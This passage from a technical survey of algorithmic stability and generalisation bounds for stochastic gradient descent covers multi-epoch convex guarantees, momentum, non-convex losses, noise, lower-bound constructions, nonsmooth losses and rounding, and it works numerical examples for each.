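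Stopping after a third of an epoch would be a mistake here. During a first pass that uses each example once, every SGD step uses an unbiased estimate of the test loss gradient, so the classical result applies to the test loss with no stability term. By that result, after one full epoch at the same step size, the averaged model is within 0.006 of the best possible test loss. Stability is needed only for later passes, which the classical argument does not cover.

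To get a guarantee for those passes, Hardt and colleagues fix T in advance and choose the step size that minimises the sum:

η = D√n / (L√(T(n + 2T))).

The expected test loss of the averaged model is then at most the expected lowest training loss plus

(DL/√n)·√((n + 2T)/T).

After K epochs, the last factor is √(2 + 1/K), which falls from √3 after one epoch towards √2 as K grows. The multi-epoch guarantee adds its margin to the expected lowest training loss, whereas the classical single-pass guarantee, with its own best step size, adds DL/√n to the best test loss. The multi-epoch guarantee could therefore be better if a model can fit its training data much more closely than any model can fit new data.

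| Epochs K | Chosen step size | Sum of step sizes | Amount above the lowest training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | 129 | 0.0077 |
| 10 | 0.00031 | 154 | 0.0065 |
| 100 | 0.000032 | 158 | 0.0063 |

These figures again use D = L = 1 and n = 50,000. The chosen step size falls almost in proportion to the number of epochs, so the total step length over a hundred epochs is only 22% greater than over one epoch. The guarantee still holds after many passes because the extra passes add little to the total.

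Another ICML referee made this objection, writing that people run more passes to lower the training loss, and that it is unclear whether more passes would lower it with such small steps. The usual step size shrinks only as 1/√T, and the referee suspected that the extra shrinkage was an artefact of the analysis. The referee who had doubted the claim about clipping read the result as showing no theoretical benefit from training beyond n steps. That reading seems fair, because the theorem shows that many passes can be safe but gives little reason to expect them to help.

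Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, proved that no algorithm can avoid a trade-off between optimisation speed and stability. The expected test loss exceeds the best possible by at most the optimisation error plus the stability bound. Statistical theory gives a lower limit on this excess for any method that learns from n examples, whatever its computing power. In the worst case, the sum therefore cannot fall below order 1/√n for smooth convex losses, or 1/n for strongly convex ones, so an algorithm that lowers the training loss faster must be less stable at the same step.

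Full-batch gradient descent has the same stability bound as SGD, 2ηL²T/n, although each of its steps uses all n examples. Its optimisation error falls as 1/T, so this error and the stability bound balance after about √n steps, when both are of order 1/√n. Each step requires n gradients, so the total is about n^1.5. SGD reaches the same order of error in a single pass, which requires only n gradients.

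### What does momentum change?

Most practitioners run SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. At each step, the heavy-ball version multiplies a running total m of past gradients by a factor θ between 0 and 1, adds the new gradient, and moves the parameters by −ηm. Each gradient therefore keeps moving the model for many steps, by a total of η/(1 − θ) times its length. With the common choice θ = 0.9, that is ten times as far as in plain SGD, and the same is true of the swapped example's gradient. Hardt and colleagues suggested that momentum might speed up training but harm generalisation.

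For full-batch descent on quadratic losses, Chen and colleagues found that Nesterov's method, a form of momentum that increases θ towards 1 during training, reduces the optimisation error as 1/T² instead of 1/T, but its stability bound grows as T²/n instead of T/n. The two terms are therefore equal after about n^(1/4) steps. With 50,000 examples, that is about 15 steps, compared with about 220 for ordinary descent. At that point the total is 1/√n for both methods, up to constants. For heavy-ball momentum with a fixed θ, the stability bound still grows as T/n.

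Chen and colleagues conjectured that these bounds hold for all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren later refuted this for Nesterov's method by constructing a convex problem on which the method's uniform stability worsens exponentially with the number of training steps T.

Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, obtained a much milder result for SGD by measuring stability on average. They bound the expected squared distance between two models whose datasets differ in one randomly drawn example. For heavy-ball momentum on nonnegative, smooth, convex losses, it is at most

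(8eβη²/n) × [2(1 + θ)²/(1 − θ)³ + T/((1 − θ)²n)] × (sum of the expected training losses over the T steps),

where e is Euler's number. At the same η, momentum worsens the bound on the distance by a factor of order 1/(1 − θ)^(3/2) at most, which is about 32 for θ = 0.9. Much of this is simply the effect of longer steps. If one holds η/(1 − θ) fixed instead, the term in T no longer depends on θ, and for runs much longer than 1/(1 − θ) epochs that term dominates.

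The bound contains training losses where the theorem for plain SGD had L. A nonnegative β-smooth loss has a squared gradient of at most 2β times its value, so an example the model already fits well can move the parameters only slightly. The convex theorem counts every step as if its gradient had length L, even late in training when most gradients may be tiny. In the new bound, steps taken at a low training loss add less. If the training losses fall fast enough for their sum to stay finite, the distance bound grows only as √T.

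The theorem covers every θ below 1, whereas an earlier analysis of heavy-ball SGD required strong convexity and very little momentum. However, the permitted step size falls from 0.33/β without momentum to about 0.0025/β at θ = 0.9. Lei and colleagues also prove that, with suitable step sizes, the expected test loss comes within order 1/√n of the best possible after any sufficiently large number of passes. If some model has a test loss below 1/n, this gap shrinks to order 1/n. As in the 2016 guarantee, the chosen step size shrinks as the number of passes grows.

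Lei and colleagues show that, for SGD with Nesterov's method and any schedule of θ, the average squared distance grows at most polynomially with T. This does not contradict Attia and Koren, who studied full-batch descent and the worst pair of datasets.

They also ran the two-run comparison directly, training logistic regression on eight datasets of 2,000 to 581,012 examples and on copies with one training example changed. Over 100 repetitions of each setting, the distance between the two models' parameters increased with the step size and θ, as the bound predicts. This distance can grow without an equal change in the generalisation gap.

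## What changes when the loss is not convex?

The convex theorem works because a step on a shared example never drives the two runs further apart. Neural network losses are not convex, so this protection disappears. If the two models are v and w and the loss is β-smooth, their gradients on a shared example differ by at most β‖v − w‖. After the step,

distance ≤ ‖v − w‖ + η‖g(v) − g(w)‖ ≤ (1 + ηβ)‖v − w‖.

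Two models near the top of a hill reach this limit. On the loss −βw²/2, a gradient step moves w to (1 + ηβ)w, so it multiplies the distance between any two models by 1 + ηβ. As a result, when training passes close to a ridge between two valleys, changing one example can change which valley it ends in. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017) call this problem "fence-sitting" in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*.

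When the loss is not convex, any difference the swapped example creates between the two training runs can grow for the rest of training. With η = 0.01 and β = 10, each step can multiply the distance between their weights by up to 1 + ηβ = 1.1, so the distance can double about every seven steps. For L = 1 and 50,000 examples, the bound on the expected distance exceeds 1 after about 130 steps.

### The burn-in argument

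Hardt and colleagues slow this growth by shrinking the step size as c/t, where t is the step number and c is a constant. The factors from step t + 1 to step T then multiply to at most

exp(βc × [1/(t + 1) + … + 1/T]) ≤ (T/t)^(βc),

which is a power of T instead of an exponential. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, explain that this is why stability proofs usually require such small steps. The product stays polynomial in T only if the step sizes add up to no more than order log T.

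Early pushes are still the most dangerous, because the steps are largest then and the difference has the longest time to grow. But SGD is unlikely to draw any particular example early. Pick a cut-off t₀. The chance that SGD draws the swapped example in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. For those runs, assume the worst, a difference in loss of 1, which is the maximum if losses lie between 0 and 1. In all other runs the two models are still identical at step t₀. From then on, the expected push at step t is 2cL/(tn), and later steps multiply it by at most (T/t)^(βc). Adding up these contributions and multiplying by L gives

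ε ≤ t₀/n + [2L²/(β(n − 1))] × (T/t₀)^(βc).

(The n − 1 appears because only a fraction 1 − 1/n of the steps use shared examples.) A later cut-off raises the first term and lowers the second. The best choice is roughly

t₀ = (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1)),

which gives the theorem:

ε ≤ [(1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)] × (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1)).

Ignoring constants, this bound is T^(βc/(βc+1))/n. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (2025) still gives it as the generalisation guarantee for SGD on non-convex losses.

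### Ten epochs with shrinking steps

Take 50,000 examples, ten epochs (T = 500,000), L = 1 and c = 0.1.

| Smoothness β | βc | Best cut-off t₀ | Bound on the gap | With 100 times the data, still ten epochs, the bound is divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 316 | 0.013 | 10 |
| 30 | 3 | 12,600 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 131,000 | 2.9 (vacuous) | 1.5 |

For β = 10, a burn-in of only 316 steps is enough to make the bound useful. Starting the recursion at step 1 would give a useless bound of about 2. For β = 100, the best cut-off comes after the first epoch, by which time SGD has probably already drawn the swapped example.

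The bound falls as 1/n when the number of steps is fixed, but only as n^(−1/(βc+1)) when the number of epochs is fixed. The fastest such rate in the table is 1/√n, and when βc = 10 the bound barely falls. This is still better than the convex theorem with a constant step size, where more data at fixed epochs did not lower the bound. The improvement comes from the shrinking step sizes. With the same step sizes and β = 10, the convex theorem would give a bound of 0.00005.

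The steps are too small for ordinary training. They add up to 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/500,000), or about 1.37, compared with 5,000 for the constant step size of 0.01 used earlier. The first epoch contributes 1.14 of this and the other nine only 0.23. Doubling the total would take about 450 billion steps, or nine million epochs. Since no gradient is longer than L = 1, each model ends up at most 1.37 from its starting point, so the two are at most 2.74 apart. When β = 100, this limit on distance gives a slightly better bound than the theorem does.

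Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, note that with such steps SGD may need exponentially many iterations before standard theory guarantees that it gets near a point where the gradient is zero. Ma and colleagues compared step-size schedules by training the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. Steps proportional to 1/√t trained it faster and to higher accuracy than steps proportional to 1/t.

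Hardt and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why neural networks can train for many epochs and still generalise well. The theorem shows that non-convexity alone does not rule out a useful bound over several epochs, but it is a weak explanation of practice because practitioners use much larger steps than it assumes. A larger c would let the parameters move further, but it would also raise the exponent of T in the bound. Weight decay of strength μ lowers the growth factor to 1 + η(β − μ), but μ would have to be comparable to β to make much difference.

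### Can a better proof remove the problem?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, argue that the analysis for c/t steps is too pessimistic. Writing a for βc, and assuming that a is small and T exceeds n, they state a bound of

ε ≤ 2L²Tᵃ/n^(1+a)

for SGD that shuffles its data, and a similar one with an extra factor of log n for random draws. Instead of choosing one cut-off, they average over the step at which SGD first uses the swapped example. For β = 5 and c = 0.1, with the same data and training time as before, their bound is 0.00013 where the original theorem gives 0.0016.

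However, the proof of the tighter upper bound appears to have a gap. It conditions on the step at which SGD first uses the swapped example, so the example is certain to affect that update, yet the proof weights this effect by 1/n. Counting the full effect seems to give a bound of the same order as the original theorem, so the tighter bound is best treated as unproved.

Their lower bound doesn't depend on that step. They construct a quadratic saddle, which is a loss that curves upward in some directions and downward in another. They then choose two versions of the swapped example that push the model opposite ways along the downward direction. SGD has about a 63% chance of drawing this example in the first n steps, and the difference between the two resulting models then grows by a factor of about (T/n)ᵃ. This makes ε at least Tᵃ/(6n^(1+a)), the same order as their upper bound.

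With a constant step size, the same kind of saddle gives

ε ≥ exp(aT/2)/n²,

where a is now a constant that depends on the step size. The two runs separate exponentially, as the factor 1 + ηβ suggested they could. Both constructions use a loss that falls without limit along the downward direction, whereas the original theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1. On such a loss the difference could never exceed 1. The saddle is therefore not evidence that real networks behave this way, but it does rule out a better general bound from smoothness alone. Any improvement for constant steps needs some further assumption about the loss, the data or the algorithm.

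One option is to replace β, the worst curvature anywhere, with a measure closer to the curvature along the path training takes. Zhang and colleagues build on a 2018 result by Kuzborskij and Lampert that does this for on-average stability. It uses the expected curvature at the starting point plus a correction for how far training moves. The theorem still requires step sizes that shrink as 1/t, and it also limits the constant c. In the example with β = 10, c could be no more than about 0.00005, roughly 2,000 times smaller than before.

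### Full-batch descent has no burn-in

In full-batch gradient descent, the swapped example has weight 1/n in every gradient, so the two models differ from the first step. The average push per step is the same as in SGD. But early in an SGD run, the swapped example has usually had no effect, and occasionally a large one, which the cap of 1 on the loss limits. Full-batch descent produces a small difference every time, which the cap does not limit.

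When βc = 1, the recursion from step 1 gives a full-batch bound of 2cL²T/n. With c = 0.1 and 50,000 examples, this bound is 2 after 500,000 steps, compared with 0.013 for SGD. But 500,000 full-batch steps are 500,000 epochs. Ten epochs of full-batch descent take only ten steps, and the bound is then 0.00004.

*Beyond Lipschitz* (Nikolakakis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) proves a full-batch bound of order T^(βc)·√(log T)/n for step sizes of c/t with βc below 1. At βc = 1/2 this bound grows slightly faster than √T, whereas the SGD bound grows as the cube root of T. But the theorem doesn't require the loss to be Lipschitz or bounded above. It replaces L with the size of the gradients that occur during training, which can be much smaller.

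Charles and Papailiopoulos constructed a simple one-layer network, with several local minima, on which SGD is stable and full-batch descent is not. They regard this as another sign that SGD generalises better, but Nikolakakis and colleagues cite experiments in which full-batch training generalised about as well as SGD. The constructed network shows that random sampling can matter for stability, but one example can't establish how often it does.

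### Adding noise

Randomness can also remove β from the bound. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise with variance 2ητ to every parameter after each gradient step, where τ is the temperature. Near a ridge, the noise determines which valley the model enters, and a small change in the data only slightly changes the probability of entering each one.

The proof compares probability distributions instead of individual models, and the calculation is short if each step uses the full gradient. From any given point, swapping one example moves the centre of the next step by at most 2ηL/n. A standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then at most

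(2ηL/n)²/(4ητ) = ηL²/(n²τ)

for that step. These amounts add up over training. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected losses differ by at most the square root of half the total, so

ε ≤ (L/n) × √(sum of the step sizes/(2τ)).

The factor 1 + ηβ does not appear, because each comparison starts both runs from the same point. Mou and colleagues proved a bound of the same order for noisy steps on single examples, with an extra term k₀/n for any early steps that are too large relative to the noise. The bound grows with the square root of the total step length, more slowly than the convex bound for ordinary SGD.

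For 500,000 full-gradient steps with η = 0.01, n = 50,000, L = 1 and τ = 1, the bound is 0.001. But in a model with a million parameters, the noise added at each step has a length of about 141, while the gradient moves the model by at most 0.01. Reducing the noise to the length of that gradient step requires lowering the temperature τ to 5 × 10⁻⁹, which raises the bound to 14. The number of parameters does not appear explicitly in the formula, but noise is added to every one of them.

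*Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2023) also removes the bound's growth with training time, even for a fixed step size. The result requires the loss to be smooth and dissipative. Dissipative roughly means that gradient steps move the parameters back towards the origin when they are far from it.

These guarantees describe a different algorithm from the one most people run. Ordinary SGD is also noisy, but its noise comes from the choice of examples and is much stronger in some directions than in others. *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD* (2022) points out that it is unclear whether equal noise in all directions is a suitable substitute. An alternative is to leave training unchanged and add noise only in the analysis, once, to the current weights. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient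 Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) says this single perturbation is more stable than noise that accumulates over all the steps because it is smaller.

### Assuming that every stationary point is a minimum

Charles and Papailiopoulos kept the algorithm and restricted the loss instead. Let F be the training loss and F* its lowest value. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires that

½‖gradient of F‖² ≥ ρ(F − F*)

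everywhere, for some ρ above zero. The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimum, although F need not be convex. Under this condition, removing one example changes the expected loss on that example by at most

2L²/(ρ(n − 1)) + a term of order L√((F − F*)/ρ).

With L = 1, ρ = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the first term is 0.004, the same as the strongly convex bound with γ = 0.01. The second term shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so longer training lowers the bound in this theorem. Step size affects the bound only through how well the algorithm converges.

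The condition requires a very orderly loss. Charles and Papailiopoulos show that deep networks with linear activations satisfy it almost everywhere, but such networks can only compute linear functions of their inputs. Their uniform stability result also assumes that the minimisers for neighbouring datasets match up in a particular way, an assumption they call "extremely strict". This assumption generally fails when a loss has infinitely many global minima.

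Nikolakakis and colleagues raise a further objection to a closely related bound that assumes a training loss of zero is attainable. If β is at most nρ/4, the assumptions already imply that the minimiser has zero test loss, so there is no test loss to explain. If β is larger, the bound is vacuous. They add that in practice ρ varies with the dataset, whereas these theorems need one value for all datasets.

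### Following only the direction of the weights

Ma and colleagues showed how to allow larger steps without added noise or the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number r multiplies its output by r^H. For example, doubling every weight multiplies the output by eight in a three-layer network without bias terms, whose units pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero. If the sign of the output decides between two classes, this rescaling changes no predictions, so they depend only on the direction w/‖w‖.

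A step of size η on the weights changes their direction as much as a step of size η‖w‖^(H−2) would if the weights had length 1. Ma and colleagues use a loss that is zero for a correct prediction and equal to the size of the output for a wrong one. SGD can lower this loss by shrinking the weights, so their length falls during training. If H = 3 and the length falls as 1/√t, steps of order 1/√t on the weights are equivalent to steps of order 1/t on the direction, so the burn-in proof applies to the direction.

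The choice of step-size schedule matters for optimisation because step sizes of 0.1/√t add up to about 141 over 500,000 steps, about a hundred times the total for 0.1/t. When Ma and colleagues trained a three-layer network with step sizes proportional to 1/(t‖w‖), it reached about the same training accuracy as with 1/√t, and both schedules did better than 1/t.

The theorem measures training and test loss after rescaling the weights to length 1, so it bounds the gap only for the direction of the weights. It also requires the labels to be noisy, so that even the best direction has a test loss above zero, and the training loss never to fall below half that test loss. The gap can vanish with more data only under some such restriction, because if the training loss fell lower, the gap would be at least half the best test loss. But this restriction excludes networks that fit noisy labels completely.

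The resulting bound has order T^(m/(m+1))/n when the loss is smooth, where m depends on the smoothness and range of the loss. Ma and colleagues give a toy loss to show that their assumptions for generalisation and optimisation are compatible. Its constants make m at least 34, so the bound tends to zero only if T grows more slowly than about n^1.03, which allows barely more than one epoch. With 50,000 examples and ten epochs, the bound is about 8, but the toy loss never exceeds 2.83.

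## Is the growth with training time real or a product of the proof?

A bound can rise with training time just because its proof is loose. To find out whether the growth is real, we have to check separately whether the instability ε, the generalisation gap and the test loss grow.

### A loss on which the convex bound is exact

Zhang and colleagues proved that nobody can improve the bound for smooth convex losses by more than a constant factor. Their loss is ½wᵀAw − y·xᵀw, where x is an input, y its label and A a fixed matrix that sets the curvature in each direction. They choose the swapped example so that its old and new inputs, x and x′, differ along a direction with curvature λ. The expected distance between the two runs then obeys an equation instead of an inequality:

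E δₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)·E δₜ + (η/n)‖x − x′‖.

If λ = 0, nothing pulls the runs back together, and every step adds the same amount to the distance between them. (Zhang and colleagues make the loss linear far from its minimum to keep the gradients bounded.) For L = 1, ε is then at least the sum of the step sizes divided by 2n, which is a quarter of the upper bound. A positive λ makes the distance level off, and the same method shows that ε can be as large as 1/(16γn) for γ-strongly convex losses, which is also of the same order as the upper bound.

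A simpler example removes the factor of four and settles the question about the gap. Let each example z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the loss be −wz, which is convex, smooth and 1-Lipschitz. A step on z adds ηz to w. If w starts at zero, its average over SGD's random choices after T steps is ηT·z̄, where z̄ is the mean of the n training examples. Changing one example from −1 to +1 raises this average by 2ηT/n, which equals the upper bound that Hardt and colleagues proved.

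The test loss is zero for every w, because z averages zero. The training loss is −w·z̄, which averages −ηT/n over datasets. The expected gap is therefore exactly ηT/n, which grows for as long as training lasts. If w must stay between −1 and 1, the expected gap cannot exceed the average absolute value of z̄, about 0.8/√n.

The test loss can also rise when the loss function is smooth and convex, as it did in the mean-estimation problem. That rise was small and shrank as the dataset grew.

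### Why kinks make training less stable

Some convex losses are not smooth. The hinge loss of support vector machines, for example, falls in a straight line and then abruptly turns flat. The gradient jumps at such a kink, so two nearly identical models can step in opposite directions. If the loss is |w|, the step size is 0.01 and the two models start at 0.001 and −0.001, one step on the same example moves them to −0.009 and 0.009, nine times as far apart.

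Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how far this can go. When one expands the squared distance after a shared step, convexity still keeps the inner product from being negative. The step can therefore add at most 4η²L² to the squared distance. Over T steps this comes to 4η²L²T, or a distance of 2ηL√T. With the pushes from the swapped example included, the distance is at most

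2ηL√T + 4ηLT/n.

The new term does not contain n. The swapped example has to separate the two runs only once, by any amount, and kinks in the loss on the other examples can do the rest. (While T is below n, SGD may not have used the swapped example yet, which reduces the expected size of the term by a factor of about T/n.)

Bassily and colleagues also constructed a loss that makes the runs separate at this rate. On the shared examples the loss is max(0, w₁ − ν, w₂ − ν, …), which is flat around the origin and rises when any coordinate exceeds a tiny threshold ν. A run that uses only these examples never leaves the origin. The swapped example has a slightly sloping loss that moves all the coordinates past ν. Each later step on a shared example pushes a different coordinate back by η. These steps are at right angles, so k of them move the model about η√k.

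The construction needs a new coordinate for every step, up to 1/η² of them, and training must start exactly at the origin. Bassily and colleagues point out that it would fail with random initialisation, and they leave open whether another construction could work with it.

With the step size that is best for a single epoch, 1/√n, the bound is vacuous. Much smaller steps, of order n^(−3/2), restore a guarantee that the test loss is within order 1/√n of the best possible, but the run then takes about n² steps. With 10,000 examples, that is 100 million steps, or 10,000 epochs, to match the order of error that SGD reaches in one.

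### What can go wrong in the second epoch

Instability alone does not prove that the test loss gets worse. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that for convex losses with kinks it can. From the end of the second epoch up to n epochs, the worst-case excess test loss is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T,

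until it reaches a ceiling. The first term falls as SGD covers the distance to a good model, and the second is overfitting.

At η = 1/√n, a single epoch achieves excess test loss of order 1/√n, the best possible. After a second epoch with the same step size, η√T equals √2 for every n, so the worst-case excess no longer shrinks as n grows. A smaller step size helps only partly. The sum is smallest when η is about T^(−3/4), where it is of order T^(−1/4). Getting back to 1/√n therefore requires T = n², or n epochs, the same number that Bassily and colleagues needed.

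The construction behind this result makes SGD's parameters encode the training set. It starts from a list of more than 2ⁿ well-separated directions. Each example is a random subset of the list that includes any given direction with probability one half. The loss penalises a model for pointing along a direction that the example contains. The list is long enough that it probably includes at least one direction, u₀, that none of the n training examples contains. Moving along u₀ adds no loss on the training data but adds loss on half of all new examples. This direction plays the same role as the hidden coordinate in the problem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but the new construction needs only about 512n parameters instead of about 2ⁿ.

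SGD would not find u₀ from this part of the loss alone, because it is flat around the starting point. Vansover-Hager and colleagues therefore modify the loss so that each step encodes its example in the parameters. After one epoch the parameters encode the whole training set, which determines u₀. Another term in the loss has a kink at the starting point, and its gradient depends on the encoded examples. Once the whole training set is encoded, this gradient moves the parameters along u₀, one block of coordinates at a time. They move a distance of order η√T in that direction, and no training example's gradient moves them back.

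The trick cannot work during the first epoch. Any direction that the record singled out early would still have an even chance of appearing in the next example, which would then penalise the model for following it. If SGD draws examples with replacement instead of shuffling them, it needs about n·ln n steps to see them all, or roughly 92,000 steps (nine epochs) for 10,000 examples. The same overfitting can occur after that.

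The table compares the two kinds of loss for n = 10,000, η = 0.01 and L = 1, with parameters in a ball of radius 1. The losses of two such models can differ by at most 2, so any bound above 2 is vacuous. The guarantees apply to the parameters averaged over the run.

| Loss | Epochs | Stability bound | Guaranteed limit on excess test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Smooth | 2 | 0.04 | 0.028 |
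| With kinks | 1 | 2.04 (vacuous) | 0.01 |
| With kinks | 2 | 2.9 (vacuous) | none; the worst case is of order one |

"Of order one" means that the excess does not shrink as n grows, but the proven excess may still be small. At these values of n and η, the explicit constant in the two-epoch proof gives an excess of only about 0.006, for a loss with L of up to 4. When L is 4 and η is 1/√n, the one-epoch guarantee is 8.5/√n, which stays above 0.006 until n reaches nearly two million. For runs of 34 epochs or more, the constant in the proof is about 1/24,000. The theorem therefore does not establish that a second epoch ruins a model trained on 10,000 examples, though the true worst case may be far worse, because proofs of this kind seldom aim for good constants.

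### Why does the first epoch succeed?

After one epoch on a loss with kinks, the stability bound is vacuous, but the guarantee on the test loss is as good as for a smooth loss. A sharper stability proof could not close this difference, because the gap between training and test loss can be large. Vansover-Hager and colleagues improved on a 2022 result by Koren and others by constructing problems where this gap is of order η√n after one epoch. With step size η = 1/√n, the gap does not shrink as the dataset grows, even though the test loss is optimal.

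In these problems the training loss is, unexpectedly, higher than the test loss. The construction again uses a long list of directions, but now a fresh example contains any given direction with probability only 1/(4n²). The list is long enough that some direction probably appears in all of the first n/16 training examples and in none of the others. SGD records those early examples, then moves along the shared direction while it processes the rest. The final model has high loss on the first sixteenth of its training data but low loss on almost any new example.

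The classical single-epoch guarantee, which relies on fresh examples and has a short proof, explains this low test loss. A theorem that bounds the training loss and the gap separately cannot explain it, because both are large and cancel each other out.

At step t of the first epoch, the example zₜ is independent of the current model wₜ, so the expected loss of wₜ on zₜ is its expected test loss. Let w* be the model with the lowest test loss, and let g be the gradient at step t. After the step,

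‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η⟨g, wₜ − w*⟩ + η²L².

By convexity, the inner product is at least ℓ(wₜ, zₜ) − ℓ(w*, zₜ), whose expected value is the expected excess test loss of wₜ. Summing the inequalities over T steps cancels all the squared distances except the first, D², and the last, which cannot be negative. The expected excess test loss, averaged over the run, is therefore at most D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2, the classical bound given earlier.

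By convexity, this limit also holds for the averaged model. Its value in the table is 0.01 for both kinds of loss, because the derivation doesn't use smoothness. The derivation also doesn't use the final model's training loss or the effect of swapping an example.

The derivation fails at the first step of the second epoch, because wₜ then depends on zₜ. From the end of that epoch, stability gives the right order for the worst case. Neither method works between these two points, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues left open how quickly the test loss can deteriorate during the second epoch.

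### Bad stability with a vanishing gap

Uniform stability can also remain poor on a problem where training goes well. *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers* (Park, Şimşekli and Erdogdu, 2022) gives an example with a single parameter w between 0 and 4. Each data point is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The loss on a 1 is (w − 1)², which has its only minimum at w = 1. The loss on a 0 is the smaller of (w − 1)² and ½ + ½(w − 3)², which has local minima at 1 and 3 and a peak between them at 2. SGD starts from a random point and uses step size η = 1/3.

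If the training set contains only 0s, SGD ends at 1 or at 3, depending on which side of the ridge it started. If we replace one of the 0s with a 1, SGD will eventually draw that 1. One step on it takes any w above 2 down to 2 or below, where both losses pull towards 1, so training always ends at 1. The expected loss on a 1 is then zero, compared with 2 when the training set has only 0s. After enough steps ε is therefore close to 2, however large n is.

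A random dataset, however, is all 0s with probability 1/2ⁿ. On any other dataset the model ends at 1, where training and test loss are both zero. Averaged over datasets, the expected gap after long training is 0.875/2ⁿ, which is less than one millionth for 20 examples.

Park and colleagues get a better bound by counting the places SGD can reach. Suppose each step multiplies the distance between any two models by at most q, with q below 1. After k steps, the distance is at most qᵏ times what it was, so the current model is very close to one that depends only on the last k examples SGD used. There are at most nᵏ sequences of k examples, however long training lasts. If the loss instead consists of P strongly convex pieces, as in the two-valley problem, there are at most (nP)ᵏ possibilities.

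Each model on this list depends on no more than k training examples, so the others act as held-out data. Allowing for every model on the list at once gives a bound on the gap of roughly

Bk/n + B√((k·log(nP) + log(2/δ))/(2n)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here B is the most that one model's loss can vary between examples, and k needs to be about log(n)/log(1/q). The list is called a localised cover because it approximates only the models that SGD can reach, not the whole parameter space. The bound shrinks as n grows and doesn't increase with training time.

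The bound is still loose. For the two-valley problem with 10,000 examples, k is about 45 and the bound is about 1.2 at 99% confidence, on losses of up to 9. The method also works only if the influence of SGD's earlier position fades quickly. In the earlier strongly convex example, with 50,000 training examples and both η and γ equal to 0.01, k would have to be about 115,000, which is more than the number of examples. The bound is therefore vacuous, whereas uniform stability gave a bound of 0.004.

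Park and colleagues show that a close enough piecewise approximation can bring any smooth loss into this framework, but the number of pieces may be exponential in the number of parameters d, which would make the bound no better than the classical one of order √(d/n). For non-convex losses, the bound also limits only the generalisation gap, because nobody has a comparable bound on the optimisation error.

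### Rounding the parameters

The theorems so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers store parameters to finite precision. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, studied training that rounds every step to a multiple of a fixed spacing Δ. They found that rounding can stop a single example's influence from shrinking as the dataset grows, even when the loss is convex and smooth.

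Their loss is again −wz, but with z equal to 0 or 1. We can set η = Δ and make both values of z equally likely. A full-batch step is η times the fraction of 1s in the training set, which rounds to Δ if more than half the examples are 1s and to zero otherwise. If exactly half are 1s, the model never moves, but changing a single 0 to a 1 makes it move by Δ at every step. After T steps the two runs are ΔT apart, regardless of the dataset's size.

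Few datasets are so finely balanced. Shin and Park proved that, when each example can take only two values, the expected gap is at most of order ηT/√n. In the example, the expected gap is about 0.2ηT/√n with rounding and 0.25ηT/n in exact arithmetic, so rounding makes it about 80 times as large for 10,000 examples. Yet the expected test loss is almost the same with and without rounding, about −ηT/4.

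SGD does better because the two runs use the same example on most steps. With one parameter, rounding cannot push the runs apart on a shared example, and ε is at most of order T/n. With two or more parameters, each coordinate rounds separately, so rounding can push the runs apart even on a shared example, and ε can grow as T²/n for T up to n. The mechanism resembles the one for kinks, but the distance between the runs can grow by about Δ at every step, so it can grow in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square root.

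Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, restores the dilution for full-batch descent, but the generalisation gap can then depend on the number of parameters, d. Shin and Park give a problem where the gap is at least of order d^(1/4)/n after a single step.

These results matter most when Δ is comparable to the size of a step. As Δ shrinks, the upper bounds for SGD with one parameter and for random rounding approach those for exact arithmetic. Shin and Park also note that their analysis does not cover training that keeps a high-precision copy of the parameters, as much low-precision training does.

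### What remains open for typical data

For smooth convex losses, the growth of instability and of the gap with total step length is real in the worst case. For losses with kinks, the worst-case test loss deteriorates too. How fast it can deteriorate over several epochs on a smooth loss was still an open question when Vansover-Hager and colleagues published in 2025. (For non-convex losses, the saddles that Zhang and colleagues constructed showed that instability can grow exponentially.)

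None of these constructions resembles data collected in practice. Zhang and colleagues remark that practitioners do not commonly see generalisation worsen with longer training. They tried to explain this for linear models, which depend on an input x only through wᵀx. If the data vary enough in every direction they span, on-average stability is of order 1/n for any training time, with a weight-decay penalty μ that can be as small as order 1/n⁴.

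However, the theorem also limits the step size to a multiple of μ. For 10,000 examples and the weakest permitted penalty, the steps would be of order 10⁻¹⁶, so small that training would hardly progress. A stronger penalty allows larger steps, but then the result adds less to the ordinary bound for weight decay.

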